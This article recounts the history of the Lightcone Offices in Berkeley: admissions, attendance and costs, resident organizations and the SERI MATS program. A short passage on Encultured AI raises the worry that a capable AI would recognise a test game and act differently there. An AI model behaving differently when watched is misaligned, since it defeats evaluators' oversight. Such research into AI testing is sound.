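# Who worked at the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, and how the space affected AI safety work

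## What the Lightcone Offices were and how people were admitted

The Lightcone Offices were a free coworking space in downtown Berkeley, California, for people working to prevent human extinction, chiefly from advanced AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit team that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, opened the space in August 2021 and closed it on 24 March 2023. Oliver Habryka leads the team, and Ben Pace managed the offices. Members needed the team's approval, though they could bring guests. The members included people who recruited and organized for the communities around AI alignment research, as well as researchers working on alignment itself, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

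### The communities around the office

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, and many longtermists work on AI risk. The rationality community formed around LessWrong and is concerned with clear reasoning and AI. Many people in Berkeley belong to both communities, and many alignment researchers there belong to at least one.

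In summer 2022, ES and Vaidehi, two members of East Bay EA, published a guide for newcomers. They called the Berkeley community overwhelmingly longtermist and thought EA and the rationality community overlapped there far more than anywhere else. They attributed this to the town's focus on technical alignment, with organizations such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based there. A commenter added that MIRI had started elsewhere and moved to be closer to its funders. San Francisco, across the bay, had fewer rationalists and fewer people focused on AI.

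According to the guide, Berkeley could be hard for someone who arrived knowing nobody. Funders and people seeking funding moved in the same circles, and ES and Vaidehi warned of social dynamics that a newcomer would not easily see. They recommended the coworking spaces as good places to meet people over meals, for anyone who worked there or had an invitation.

### Why it began in a WeWork

In the podcast episode *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka TBC Episode*, Habryka traces the office to interviews his team held with LessWrong's main contributors between about 2019 and 2021. Contributors wanted to find better co-founders or a place to engage deeply with ideas, and new website features could not provide either. Then the pandemic drove many people out of the Bay Area, and Habryka saw a chance to build in-person facilities almost from scratch.

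In 2021 the team ran a retreat and, at the end, asked the guests whether they would join a permanent campus. Habryka remembers 75 to 80 percent of them saying they would seriously consider moving. The team acknowledged that the timing favored a yes, since the guests had just spent a year and a half largely shut up at home. The team considered sites in San Francisco's Presidio and on Treasure Island, but chose the Berkeley side of the bay because most of the people it wanted to work with already lived there.

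The offices were a trial run for that campus. The team rented ready-made office space from WeWork and had its first rooms running within three weeks. An ordinary lease would have taken longer to sign and committed the team for 12 to 24 months. Habryka and Pace explained in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) that they did not yet know whether people even wanted an office, so the team took three-month leases. It eventually turned a whole floor of the building into coworking space.

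The trial ran longer than its design was suited to. The team spent about a year working out where to move permanently, and kept paying WeWork's higher rent because it often wanted to be able to leave within two months. In March 2022 Habryka and Pace toured a Buddhist college near the downtown station that was renting out much of its building, but the team didn't move there.

The team hoped to grow far beyond one floor. In October 2021, Habryka announced its new name in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* and invited ideas for a campus of 1,000 people. He described the new office as a space for organizations working on the long-term future, but it also admitted many individuals.

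The team eventually bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, as its campus and planned to move the office there. Habryka signed the final purchase agreement on 8 November 2022, the week the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and a major funder of EA projects. Habryka had been losing confidence in the EA and alignment world for some time, and the collapse sharply reduced it further. On 26 January 2023, Pace told members that the office would close in March and that nothing would replace it at the inn. The inn became Lighthaven, a venue mostly for programs and events, with a much smaller set of permanent residents.

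### What members received

Members had a keycard, a place to work in the open space or a private room, food and drink, and a shared Slack workspace. ES and Vaidehi told visitors to expect full meals and nap rooms at the longtermist offices, and linked this to a local habit of spending money to save time. They withheld the address for privacy, saying only that the office was close to the train station and the university.

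Lightcone also ran the Lighthouses, where visitors from out of town could book stays of up to three weeks. Guests were typically visiting the office or attending a nearby conference or retreat. Pace compared the houses to Airbnb rentals after a reader mistook them for group houses. One had already closed when he announced that the offices were closing, and the other was due to stay open for a few more months.

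Members paid nothing for any of this, which the team came to see as a mistake. When asked later how Lighthaven differed from the offices, someone on the team listed charging for things first and said that payment had made the social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic".

Habryka told a reader that Lightcone's money usually came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and in 2022 also from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the FTX exchange. Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, lists the offices and LessWrong as examples of the work the grant supported.

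### Applying for a place

Pace handled applications himself and described the process at the start of *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023), a post mainly about another organization. People from the EA, rationality or existential-risk world applied to visit or work from the offices and gave references. Pace read some of what each applicant had published, then wrote to a couple of the references he trusted to ask what they knew of the person. He found many of them surprisingly willing to answer honestly. He weighed the answers and emailed his decision, with any remaining reservations.

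An applicant could ask for as little as a week. A short visit let Pace form his own impression, which helped when the references disagreed. He would not turn someone away solely because of vague, anonymous reports of bad behavior, even serious ones, because anyone could abuse such a system.

The procedure favored people who were already known. Pace could learn a lot about a researcher who had posts on LessWrong and a former colleague in Berkeley, but very little about someone equally able who had published nothing and whose references he didn't know.

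### The criteria

When the offices closed, Pace set out what had decided most invitations. The list, in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, has three entries:

- The team admitted people whose work on reducing existential risk it respected or was actively excited about.
- It admitted people and organizations in good standing in the EA and longtermist world, along with their staff and affiliates. Signs of good standing were widely read research, major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and a record of founding organizations that had made a lot happen.
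- It kept out people who, in its view, would repel many others in the space, for example because they lacked basic social skills or frightened people. It also kept out those who it believed had broken important norms, such as by lying or committing sexual assault.

Pace wrote that good standing had dominated his choices over the previous 12 months, and that he was unhappy with the result. He thought that more and more of the people who qualified that way did not care much about ethics and had done no great work that he knew of. He was writing to justify closing the office, two months after FTX failed, and these circumstances probably influenced his judgment of the members. His account of the rule is more reliable, because he applied it himself and the account does not make him look especially good.

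The admissions process was also partly circular, because Open Philanthropy and FTX paid for much of Lightcone's work, and a large grant from either counted in favor of an applicant who wanted a desk. Lightcone's own judgment of someone's research could count for less than its funders' earlier judgment.

A reader who works on building the field in France had assumed that Lightcone would filter out effective altruists with bad ideas, and asked Pace roughly why he would admit people he did not think highly of. Pace replied that the office was there to support the EA community, and that Lightcone could not decide on its own who belonged to it. Anyone who had put in the work to become a member in good standing got in, whether or not Pace had much respect for them. He tried to ask what a "good custodian" of the community would do with the space, rather than what he or Lightcone would have liked.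 He still refused parts of the movement whose conduct he thought horrendous.

As part of this custodianship, Pace also regularly made an effort to welcome people from places with few ties to the rest of the community, such as the first effective altruist from some country, or someone from an organization or field that nobody in Berkeley knew. He did this even when the person or place did not excite him, because he thought the whole community benefited when its scattered parts knew each other. This must have offset some of the advantage that insiders got from his reliance on trusted references, though he did not say how many people came in this way.

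Good standing had an obvious weakness as a test, as Pace conceded. He expected that he would have invited Bankman-Fried if the offices had existed five years earlier, when Bankman-Fried was starting his trading firm Alameda Research, and if Bankman-Fried had asked. A reputation check would have found nothing wrong, because Bankman-Fried had been around the community for years, held the sort of ethical views it respected, and had persuaded well-regarded people to work with him and fund him.

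### How admission looked from outside

ES and Vaidehi told newcomers that they could apply for regular membership of either of Berkeley's two longtermist offices, but were unlikely to get it because space was limited and both offices were selective. They chose not to share the application link. They wrote that the criteria were "not always legible" and that rejected applicants might never learn why they were turned down.

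The guide's one rule of thumb for Lightcone was that anyone whose longtermist project did not excite the team would probably not get in. That is the first entry on Pace's list, but by his account the second mattered more at the time. A newcomer who followed the guide would therefore have polished a research plan when a well-known employer or a large grant might have helped more. The two authors were well informed and had no reason to defend the office, but they seem to have known only some of the admission criteria.

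Guests got in more easily. Both offices let members bring people in, though the rules varied, and Lightcone's members often did. Knowing a member helped a visitor in town for a few weeks more than filling in the form did.

### The people kept out

Habryka came to regret some of the refusals. In a message first written in October 2022, before FTX failed, and reproduced in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he described very strong social pressure to exclude "interesting but socially slightly awkward people". He thought that giving in to this pressure was "probably a terrible mistake" and had made the status competition around the office worse.

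Pace's third criterion, which he qualified with "sadly", partly overlaps with Habryka's but is harsher about the people it excludes. Pace described them as lacking basic social skills, while Habryka described them as only slightly awkward. The two may have had different cases in mind, or a rule meant to exclude people whom others could not work beside may have come to exclude people who were merely odd. Neither said how many people were turned away. Their absence could have mattered in a field this small, where an unusual person working alone may have something to contribute, but that is a guess, since nobody has named them.

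Habryka still thinks groups should tell people who do not fit before they build friendships and give up other options for the group's sake. In *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out* (2025), an internal memo that he later made public, he listed the offices among the places where he had learned this. His more important reason was self-protection. He believes that a community's most committed enemies tend to be former members who had invested heavily before it pushed them out. One commenter doubted that anyone can identify a hopeless case early, easily and with much confidence. The awkward people Habryka wished he had let in illustrate the difficulty, because awkwardness is easy to see in the first week, while the quality of someone's thinking usually takes longer to judge.

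Participants in SERI MATS, a training program that paired new alignment researchers with mentors, came to the office for about two and a half months. Pace would have preferred to start with a four-day workshop, get to know people there, and then invest in a smaller number of them.

### Constellation

The other main office was Constellation, which the alignment organization Redwood Research ran, also in downtown Berkeley. ES and Vaidehi described it as aimed more at organizations than at independent researchers or small projects. Besides Redwood's team, it housed staff from Open Philanthropy, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other groups, including Lightcone. Constellation was typically harder to get into than Lightcone, and as of July 2022 it had no application form.

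Lightcone was therefore the more likely option for someone doing alignment research alone on a grant, or starting a project with one or two friends. They could at least apply through a form and be judged on their own work, though they were usually rejected.

A commenter who updated the guide in 2025 listed two further options, a visiting fellows program at Constellation and a newer Berkeley coworking space called FAR Labs. FAR Labs takes both short-term visitors and long-term members and has an application form on its website.

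## How many people came: attendance, membership and cost figures

Lightcone wanted a busy office from the start. In the *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* (2023), Habryka told the host, Daniel Filan, that the team had invited 200 people in the first week to create a critical mass. How many of them accepted is unknown. The later figures count several different things:

| Figure | Date | Source | What it counts |
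|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 | Summer 2022 | ES and Vaidehi | People working from the office in any given week |
| About 140 | Summer 2022 | ES and Vaidehi | People with access |
| 100 or more | About early 2025, looking back | A reply under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, apparently by Habryka | People with more or less permanent access |
| 500 to 600 | March 2023 | Habryka, in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* | Everyone who ever used the offices, including guests and people at parties |
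| 200 to 300 | March 2023 | The same | The part of that total missing from the 2022 keycard data |

### Members and weekly users

ES and Vaidehi gave no source for their two numbers. By those numbers, fewer than three in ten people with access came in a typical week. The lower number fits a rough estimate by Pace, who counted about 40 standing desks and 40 office chairs when he worked out what Lightcone had spent on furniture.

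The figure of 100 or more dates from about two years after the office closed and comes from a comparison with Lighthaven, which had 10 to 20 permanent residents, including the Lightcone team. It is compatible with 140 if some of the people with access in summer 2022 had it only temporarily. By early 2023, Habryka had decided to grow more slowly. He told Filan that he did not want to repeat the first week's mass invitation and imagined adding about one regular a month at the inn.

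The office drew forty people a week, less than a tenth of the number the team eventually hoped to reach. In October 2021, a team member commenting on *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* described success as a Bay Area hub of perhaps 500 people within five to ten years, with smaller hubs in other cities.

### What the keycards recorded

Habryka published two graphs of keycard data for 2022. One shows how many different cardholders came each week, leaving out the first three weeks. The other shows how many days each person came over the year.

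He did not state how many individuals the data covered, but subtracting one of his totals from the other (200 from 500, or 300 from 600) leaves about 300 people. This is a rough inference, because pairing the low end of one estimate with the high end of the other gives anything from 200 to 400.

Three hundred is about twice the number of people who had access in summer 2022. Pace admitted people for short stays and regulars came and went, so many of the cardholders probably worked there only briefly.

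Attendance was also very seasonal, according to the caption on the weekly graph. Summer was probably the peak, since ES and Vaidehi wrote that programs such as SERI MATS were bringing people to Berkeley from all over that summer. They did not know how much of the activity would last afterward. Their figure of 40 a week may therefore describe the busy season, although the phrase "in any given week" suggests they meant it as a general rule.

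The keycard data leave out guests, and Habryka thought 30 to 50 percent more people came than the data showed. For 300 cardholders, that would be 90 to 150 guests in 2022. The other 50 to 210 of his 200 to 300 extra people would have come only to parties or only in months that the graphs do not cover. His estimates are consistent with each other, but they are all round numbers from one organizer.

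Keycard records don't show what people did for a living, how many hours they worked or whom they talked to. A researcher who came every day and a community builder who came once for lunch each add one to that week's count. The total of 500 to 600 includes people who only came to a party, so it far overstates how many people did AI safety work there.

### What the office cost

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka listed monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors. He guessed that Lightcone's staff time cost about $75,000 a year.

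The last item, staff time, is a yearly figure while the other three are monthly, which misled some readers. $75,000 a year is $6,250 a month, so the four items come to about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. A commenter on LessWrong added the full $75,000 to each month and got $185,000 a month, or $2.22 million a year. The same totals appear in the EA Forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, where a reader's table correctly lists staff time at $6,250 a month but still gives a monthly total of $185,000.

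Other figures from Lightcone support reading the $75,000 as a yearly amount. Its salaries started at $150,000 in October 2021, so $75,000 a year would pay for half an employee. In his June 2023 breakdown of the organization's spending, Habryka also assigned half a core staff member to the offices and the Lighthouses. At $75,000 a month, Lightcone would have been paying the equivalent of six starting salaries to run one office, but its whole campus team had four members.

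The corrected sum still understates what Lightcone spent over the office's lifetime, because it covers only one floor. The team told the reader with the table that it had rented two floors for five or six months, at about $140,000 a month, and had spent more on food during that time. It guessed that it had spent close to $3 million over the whole year and a half, compared with $2.1 million at the corrected monthly rate. The team's guess gives an estimated average of about $167,000 a month, which is closer to the mistaken $185,000 than to the corrected rate. Pace added about $136,000 for furniture, and expected Lightcone or projects it liked to reuse about half of it.

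Habryka estimated that the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, which means roughly $23,000 of the $70,000 monthly rent paid for WeWork's flexibility. He told Filan that the interest on the loan for the Rose Garden Inn was substantially lower than WeWork's rent for similar capacity.

The staff estimate may also leave out some of the time and attention the office required. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week there, and ideally about half, to notice how its culture was changing and what problems people had. He considered the loss of focus from running two sites a major drawback in itself.

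In the June 2023 breakdown, Habryka put the previous year's spending on the offices and the Lighthouses together at $2.25 million. That was about a fifth of Lightcone's $10.5 million total, most of which went on renovating the inn, and nearly twice the $1.2 million spent on LessWrong. The average of $187,500 a month is close to the commenter's $185,000 but doesn't confirm it, because the sum also covered the houses and Habryka did not say how much went to the offices.

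### Cost per person

At $116,000 a month, the office cost about $2,900 a month for each of its 40 weekly users, or $830 for each of the 140 people with access. Using the average monthly cost of $167,000 raises these figures to about $4,200 and $1,200. Those may be too high, since the team presumably rented a second floor because it expected more people. The office cost $3 million over its lifetime, or between $5,000 and $6,000 for each person who ever used it.

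The cost per weekly user is the more useful measure, because people with access who stayed away didn't use a desk or eat lunch. It also depends on whether guests are counted. If ES and Vaidehi's 40 were all members, adding Habryka's allowance for guests would bring the number of weekly users to between 52 and 60 and lower the monthly cost per person on one floor to around $2,000.

Members who wanted to stay after the closure could rent their rooms directly from WeWork. Pace quoted them $1,000 to $6,000 a month per room, depending on the number of desks, and Lightcone would not provide meals.

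### The argument over value for money

In the LessWrong comments on the closure, one reader argued that the $185,000 a month spent on the office would add more work on AI risk if it funded people in Europe. The reader assumed that 30 people worked at the office full-time and that each would get about a third less done without it, since many could afford a desk elsewhere. On those assumptions, the office added 10 person-months of work every month. The reader said the same money could pay for the salaries, lodging and office space of 50 people in Europe who would not otherwise be working on AI risk, which would add 50 person-months. The reader offered to start with five people on $20,000 a month and reach 50 by the end of the year, but conceded that this plan would take longer to get going.

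The European plan costs $3,700 per person per month. At that price, the corrected $116,000 would support about 31 people, which reduces the plan's advantage from 5:1 to about 3:1. Even in the extreme case where the office's users would have done no work without it, the European plan would yield more work under the reader's figures, at 50 person-months to the office's 30. With the corrected cost, the two would be roughly equal.

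Both versions use weak figures for the office. Thirty full-time workers seems high for a place that about 40 people used in a week, and the one-third loss of productivity was a guess. The European plan would compare better with the office if there were fewer full-time workers, and worse if the effect on their productivity were larger.

In his reply, Pace challenged the idea that 50 funded people would do 50 people's worth of useful work, though he didn't dispute the arithmetic. In his experience, people given free money take it and make a nominal effort to please the giver, and usually little comes of it. He was not surprised that someone could find 50 people to take the money, but thought it much harder to get them to do specific and difficult things. He gave the example of SERI MATS, where he had hoped that asking participants to write good LessWrong posts would be enough to produce useful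 work, but only a few had written great ones. He guessed that much stricter selection could have saved a lot of the money and kept 80 percent of the value.

Pace thought free office space was worthwhile only where teams were already working on good projects and people already had good incentives. Under those conditions, money would be used well even if the giver was not very discerning. This is a serious objection to the European plan, which depended on finding 50 newcomers within a year. By the same test, the case for the free office had also become much weaker. Pace had just told its members that their field, alignment, had little innovation and bad politics, and that he wanted to be far more selective about whom he supported.

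They also disagreed about whether money was scarce. The reader thought a severe shortage of funds was holding back useful work on AI risk, so money spent on the office came at the expense of other projects. Pace was used to having two multibillion-dollar funders who could not find enough to spend their money on, and he did not think Lightcone's budget had kept any other project from getting a grant. If he was right, a funder could have paid for both the office and the people in Europe. But his view fits 2022 better than the months after FTX collapsed, and Lightcone acknowledged in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that funding had become scarcer.

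Pace said that cost had little to do with the closure, and he expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept funding the office. He also defended spending at the full rate for the last six months, when the team already thought it would probably do something quite different afterwards. He thought the office was still worth running during that time, and that uncertainty was not a reason to cut back.

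Closing the offices may have saved the funders less than the full running cost. One commenter understood that the organizations based there had, within a few weeks, raised the money for a new office from the same funders that supported Lightcone.

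## Which organizations, researchers and programs worked there

When Pace told members in January 2023 that the office would close, three organizations had their main office there: FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured AI. In the preceding weeks he had interviewed their leaders and 13 individual members, for about 45 minutes each on average, partly to find out how the closure would affect them. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* names the organizations but not the 13 members. Most of the roughly 140 people who had access in 2022 are also unnamed, so the known names are disproportionately those of people who ran an organization or organized something for other members.

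### FAR AI

FAR AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research. Four researchers led it in 2022, according to *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, a hiring announcement from that summer. Ethan Perez had just finished a PhD at New York University, Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons were PhD candidates at UC Berkeley, and Claudia Shi was one at Columbia. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them, while many talented people wanted to work on AI safety but could not find a way into the field. FAR AI offered what it called "a technical team as a service", hiring and managing engineers and science communicators to work on safety researchers' projects at no charge to the researchers.

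The Fund for Alignment Research had six full-time-equivalent staff and four core partners in July 2022, according to its job notice *Operations Manager* (2022). It was mainly supporting the work of its own four leaders, so at that stage it was largely a way for them to staff their projects. It was also trying out collaborations with the labs of two professors, Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy gave $425,800 so that Perez could hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models, and later added $463,693 over 18 months.

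FAR AI's early projects were technical. One trained language models on written feedback, which needed less data than the usual method of learning from human ratings. FAR AI also launched a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It was recruiting engineers to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human.

Both notices mention a Berkeley office but don't name it, so FAR AI may or may not have been at Lightcone by that July. Engineers could work remotely, and the communications jobs were remote, so probably not all six staff worked in the office.

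### AI Impacts

AI Impacts worked on forecasting and strategy. Katja Grace (2022), one of its two full-time staff, described it as an online library of best guesses about the future of AI, arranged so that answers to small questions help answer large ones. One large question is how likely AI progress is to jump suddenly at around human-level performance. The answer depends partly on whether technologies often improve in jumps, which depends on historical questions such as whether penicillin abruptly changed the number of syphilis cases.

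Grace thought that one more person with general skills could do more good by improving this kind of understanding than by trying to reduce the risk directly. Her main reason was that the answers would change what people should do. For example, it would make sense to plan with the companies likely to build advanced AI if it were five years away, but slower basic research and movement building would look better if it were 20 years away. She guessed, without measuring carefully, that 10 to 100 times as much labor went into intervening as into understanding.

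It is harder to tell where AI Impacts was based. Grace listed the "variable office situation" among the drawbacks of working there. In March 2022 it had an office in San Francisco, while her colleague worked from "the bigger Rationalist/EA offices in Berkeley", which could mean Lightcone, Constellation or both. That summer, ES and Vaidehi listed AI Impacts among the organizations with staff at Constellation, but by January 2023 Pace counted Lightcone as its primary office. It may have moved, or its people may have used both buildings. It was so small that one or two people changing desks would have been enough to change its main office. It had once had as many as seven people for a summer, and Grace hoped to get back to at least four.

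### Encultured AI

Encultured was a company that planned to make a video game for testing AI. In *Announcing Encultured AI* (August 2022), Andrew Critch and Nick Hay wrote that if many people were enjoying themselves in a game world in different ways, researchers could release an experimental AI into it and watch what happened. If the AI wrecked players' property or slowly spoiled the game's culture, that would show it was not ready to act on its own in the real world. Encultured hoped eventually to challenge the leading AI labs to build systems that could play the game in a way the human players would endorse.

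Readers raised two main objections. One thought that an AI capable enough to matter would realize it was in a game, and that its behavior there would then reveal little about its behavior elsewhere. This is a serious problem for any test of this kind, and having more players doesn't fix it. Another reader, who had been part of several failed game projects, saw plenty about the AI but almost nothing about the game, and put the chance that the company would give up within a year at about 80 percent. Others pointed out that the team did include a game developer.

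About two years later, a commenter noticed that the company had moved into healthcare, and Critch writes in his Foresight Institute profile that it now does business as HealthcareAgents. Critch had been its full-time chief executive since spring 2022, while spending about a day a week as a research scientist at UC Berkeley. He also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that helps research groups with their operations. He advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of Lightcone's regular funders, and designed the fund's system for distributing donations. Someone in his position would easily have met Pace's test of good standing.

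### Independent researchers and community builders

Pace named two people who ran events at the office. Alex Mennen ran a series of math talks. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, ran sessions he called framing practica, in which people practice recognizing an abstract pattern, such as an equilibrium, where they would not normally look for it. In his research on abstraction, he wanted to know whether very different minds would settle on the same high-level concepts, because if they do, researchers have a better chance of finding human concepts inside an AI system. He was also a mentor in SERI MATS, and a scholar he supervised in 2022 mentioned that he had his own room at Lightcone.

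Pace also mentioned "the Shard Theory teams". Shard theory is an account of how people and AI systems come to have values. In a podcast interview with Quintin Pope, a leading shard theory researcher, Filan (2023) said the central question was whether a superhuman AI would single-mindedly optimize for one thing or have a jumble of desires that different situations activate. Shard theorists expect something closer to the jumble. They think training leaves a system with many partial values, picked up from whatever tended to come before a reward.

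One group of these researchers, Team Shard, formally belonged to Wentworth's part of SERI MATS, but its members worked with people across the Berkeley alignment community. According to *Team Shard Status Report*, the core team had three members, including Pope, then a PhD student. Neither the report nor Pace says which members had desks at Lightcone.

The team wanted to test the theory on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Its first evidence came from someone else's experiment with an OpenAI agent that plays Minecraft. The agent had learned in training to make a diamond pickaxe, which normally requires chopping wood and making simpler tools first. When the experimenter gave it a full stack of diamonds at the start, it still began by punching trees and making basic tools. It seemed to have come to value the steps as well as the goal. But its trainers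 had also given it smaller rewards for the steps, and it was not very competent, so it may have been confused. The team acknowledged both problems and considered the result very weak evidence.

Its own experiment used CoinRun, a simple game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. The team planned to put a trained agent into unfamiliar levels and see whether it pursued only coins, coins and a few of the things that had accompanied them in training, or coins and all of those things. Shard theory mostly predicted the last, and the team thought that an agent pursuing only coins would come close to refuting the theory. A reader then asked about an earlier study in which a CoinRun agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. The team admitted that it had not properly considered this result, and said it was switching to text adventure games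 played by language models, which it expected to be more informative.

Another reader doubted that such agents could test the theory. A weak agent might follow simple rules without valuing anything, and the reader was more interested in whether more capable systems would keep the habits of early training or drop them. The switch to language models partly answers this objection because they are more capable, but the models available in 2022 were still far less capable than the systems the theory is meant to describe.

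The community builders are much harder to identify. ES and Vaidehi mentioned them among Lightcone's members but named none. Pace described one person who had joined the office to collaborate on a project and was looking for "The next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", two of the best-known alignment researchers. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities the person hoped to find, they said they did not know much about him and were repeating something a colleague often said. Pace told the story as a complaint, so it should not be taken as representative of the whole group.

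### How SERI MATS worked

SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, was the largest program with a documented place at the office. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran it with BERI. According to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the summer 2022 announcement, the organizers believed that working one-to-one with an experienced researcher was the fastest way to learn alignment research, and that mentors' time was the scarcest resource. Each mentor therefore wrote the selection questions for their own applicants, and the organizers preferred turning away a strong candidate to accepting a weak one.

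The organizers also thought that many talented potential researchers were held back because they lacked contacts who could mentor them, peers to discuss research with, enough money or enough appetite for risk. As part of the remedy, they wanted scholars to share both housing and offices, which they thought "could be extremely beneficial for the development of new ideas". They reported promising collaboration at the office and housing they had provided for the first round.

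The summer plan began with four weeks of part-time reading and discussion online, followed by a two-week trial project with a mentor. Scholars who did well would then spend eight weeks in Berkeley, from 25 July to 16 September. The program offered $6,000 for the first two stages and another $16,000 for the third, and covered housing and office space. A reader objected that the format would put off cautious applicants, because a student could give up other summer plans and still fail the trial. The objection was fair, since the organizers had named low risk tolerance as one of the obstacles they wanted to remove.

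MATS, as the program is now called, describes this as its first full-scale cohort, with 31 scholars and seven mentors. It says the cohort spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, so the online part seems to have been a week shorter than planned.

Open Philanthropy supported the summer cohort with three grants to BERI totaling $1,008,127, or about $32,500 per scholar. It gave $2,047,268 for the following winter. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people and projects working on existential risk, paid the winter stipends.

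### Which cohorts used the office

The summer 2022 SERI MATS cohort certainly worked at the Lightcone Offices. One of Wentworth's scholars recalled that Lightcone served lunch and dinner every day during the program. A member of the Lightcone team wrote that he had spent a couple of weeks adding and furnishing a second floor for a SERI MATS cohort. This was probably the summer cohort, since 31 scholars would have been a lot to add to an office with about 40 weekly users. The team member hired another person to help run the office, then closed the extra floor when demand fell. MATS did not pay for his work, so the grants don't cover the program's full cost.

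Pace remembered stays of two and a half months, longer than the program's planned eight weeks. Some scholars may have stayed on, because the organizers offered to keep funding promising ones after the program ended, or Pace may have been rounding up.

It is unclear how much the winter cohort used the office. *SERI MATS Program*, the winter announcement, lists 17 mentors, including Wentworth, Pope and Critch, and credits Lightcone Infrastructure with supporting the program. Scholars were due in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023. Midway through, Pace announced the closure and said that waiting until late March should avoid disrupting any SERI MATS mentorships, so at least some of the mentorships must have depended on the office. But the scholar who described the summer meals later referred to "the new SERI MATS offices" when advising future participants. Most likely, the winter scholars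 worked mainly somewhere else and some of them, or their mentors, still used Lightcone.

The organizers said they had provided an office for the first cohort, but did not say which one. The Lightcone Offices had been open for three months when Open Philanthropy funded the cohort in November 2021, so they could plausibly have been the office it used.

### Where the users went

FAR AI opened a coworking space, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed. This is very likely the replacement office that a commenter had heard the resident organizations were raising money for. Six months later it had about 30 members, most of them from four anchor organizations. By December, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it had about 40 members and housed FAR AI, AI Impacts, MATS and several independent researchers. FAR AI and AI Impacts, two of Lightcone's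 three resident organizations, were therefore still sharing an office, now with MATS, the program that had sent Lightcone many visitors. FAR AI did not name the fourth anchor organization or mention Encultured.

Independent researchers benefited less from the change. FAR Labs charged members dues to cover running costs and gave priority to organizations. When it opened applications to outsiders, it wanted one to three more organizations and perhaps a handful of individuals, for a total of 40 to 50 people. Lightcone had charged nothing and given far more people access.

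FAR Labs is still running in 2026. It serves lunch and dinner every day, has a 50-person event space, and lets visitors stay free for up to four weeks, according to FAR AI's *Programs* page. Longer memberships are paid. FAR AI grew from six staff in 2022 to 12 by the end of 2023, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports the commitments it won during 2025. It now also makes grants, using $12 million that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) provided for that purpose.

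MATS has spread to several locations. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that of the 36 scholars who continued their research after the main program in spring 2024, 11 percent, or about four people, worked at FAR Labs. About 45 percent worked at an AI safety office in London, and the rest worked remotely. In 2026 the main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, runs in both Berkeley and London, and has seven tracks, which cover policy and biosecurity as well as technical research. MATS has its own offices, where scholars can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months. Team Shard was also still active in 2026. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* was written by someone who was on the team from January to March that year, when Alex Turner and Alex Cloud were the mentors.

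Lightcone also kept hosting MATS, but charged for it. For one later cohort, MATS paid well over $100,000 to use two and a half of Lighthaven's buildings for two months. Other groups can also rent space there. *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* listed the usual price as $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower rates for projects that Lightcone thinks are good for the world.

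## What users and organizers said about collaboration and networking

### Learning alignment at the office

In a comment on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, someone who worked there in the summer of 2022, during SERI MATS, expressed thanks. Before that, they had no other alignment people around them. They estimated that being able to talk to many researchers and aspiring researchers at Lightcone made them learn alignment more than three times as fast.

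The writer was almost certainly Thomas Larsen, one of Wentworth's scholars that summer. In a testimonial for MATS, Larsen gave the same figure but credited the program. He wrote that without it he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, on his own because he liked the math. He said MATS gave him a much deeper view of the alignment problem and let him concentrate on what confused him most.

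The two statements probably describe one improvement. Larsen got access to the office, the mentor and the other 30 scholars at about the same time, and he had no reason to work out which had helped most. A better test would compare scholars in the same program who worked in different buildings. Larsen returned for the winter cohort, when most scholars were probably working somewhere other than Lightcone, but he gave no separate estimate for it. He had also been teaching himself one obscure theory, so he had a lot to gain from the first person who explained which problems matter. An established researcher would presumably have gained less.

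Larsen and Eli Lifland's 2022 survey of alignment research, which describes who was working on what and why, was mostly Larsen's project during SERI MATS, and it credits conversations with other participants. The program had brought those participants together, and they could have had the same conversations in any shared office. Still, a building full of people with different research agendas must have been convenient for writing such a survey.

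### What Pace heard in his interviews

Pace's interviews before the closure covered more people and took roughly 12 hours in total. He discussed the closure with interviewees and asked how they thought the wider community was working. The conversations made him more hopeful about building things for the community in future, because he learned of "a number of positive effects" he had not known about.

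He didn't list those effects, which would be the best available evidence of what the office did for its members. His admission still carries some weight, because he made it in the message announcing the closure and it did not help his case. However, the people he interviewed had reason to describe the office favorably, since they were about to lose a free workspace and were talking to the man who had let them in.

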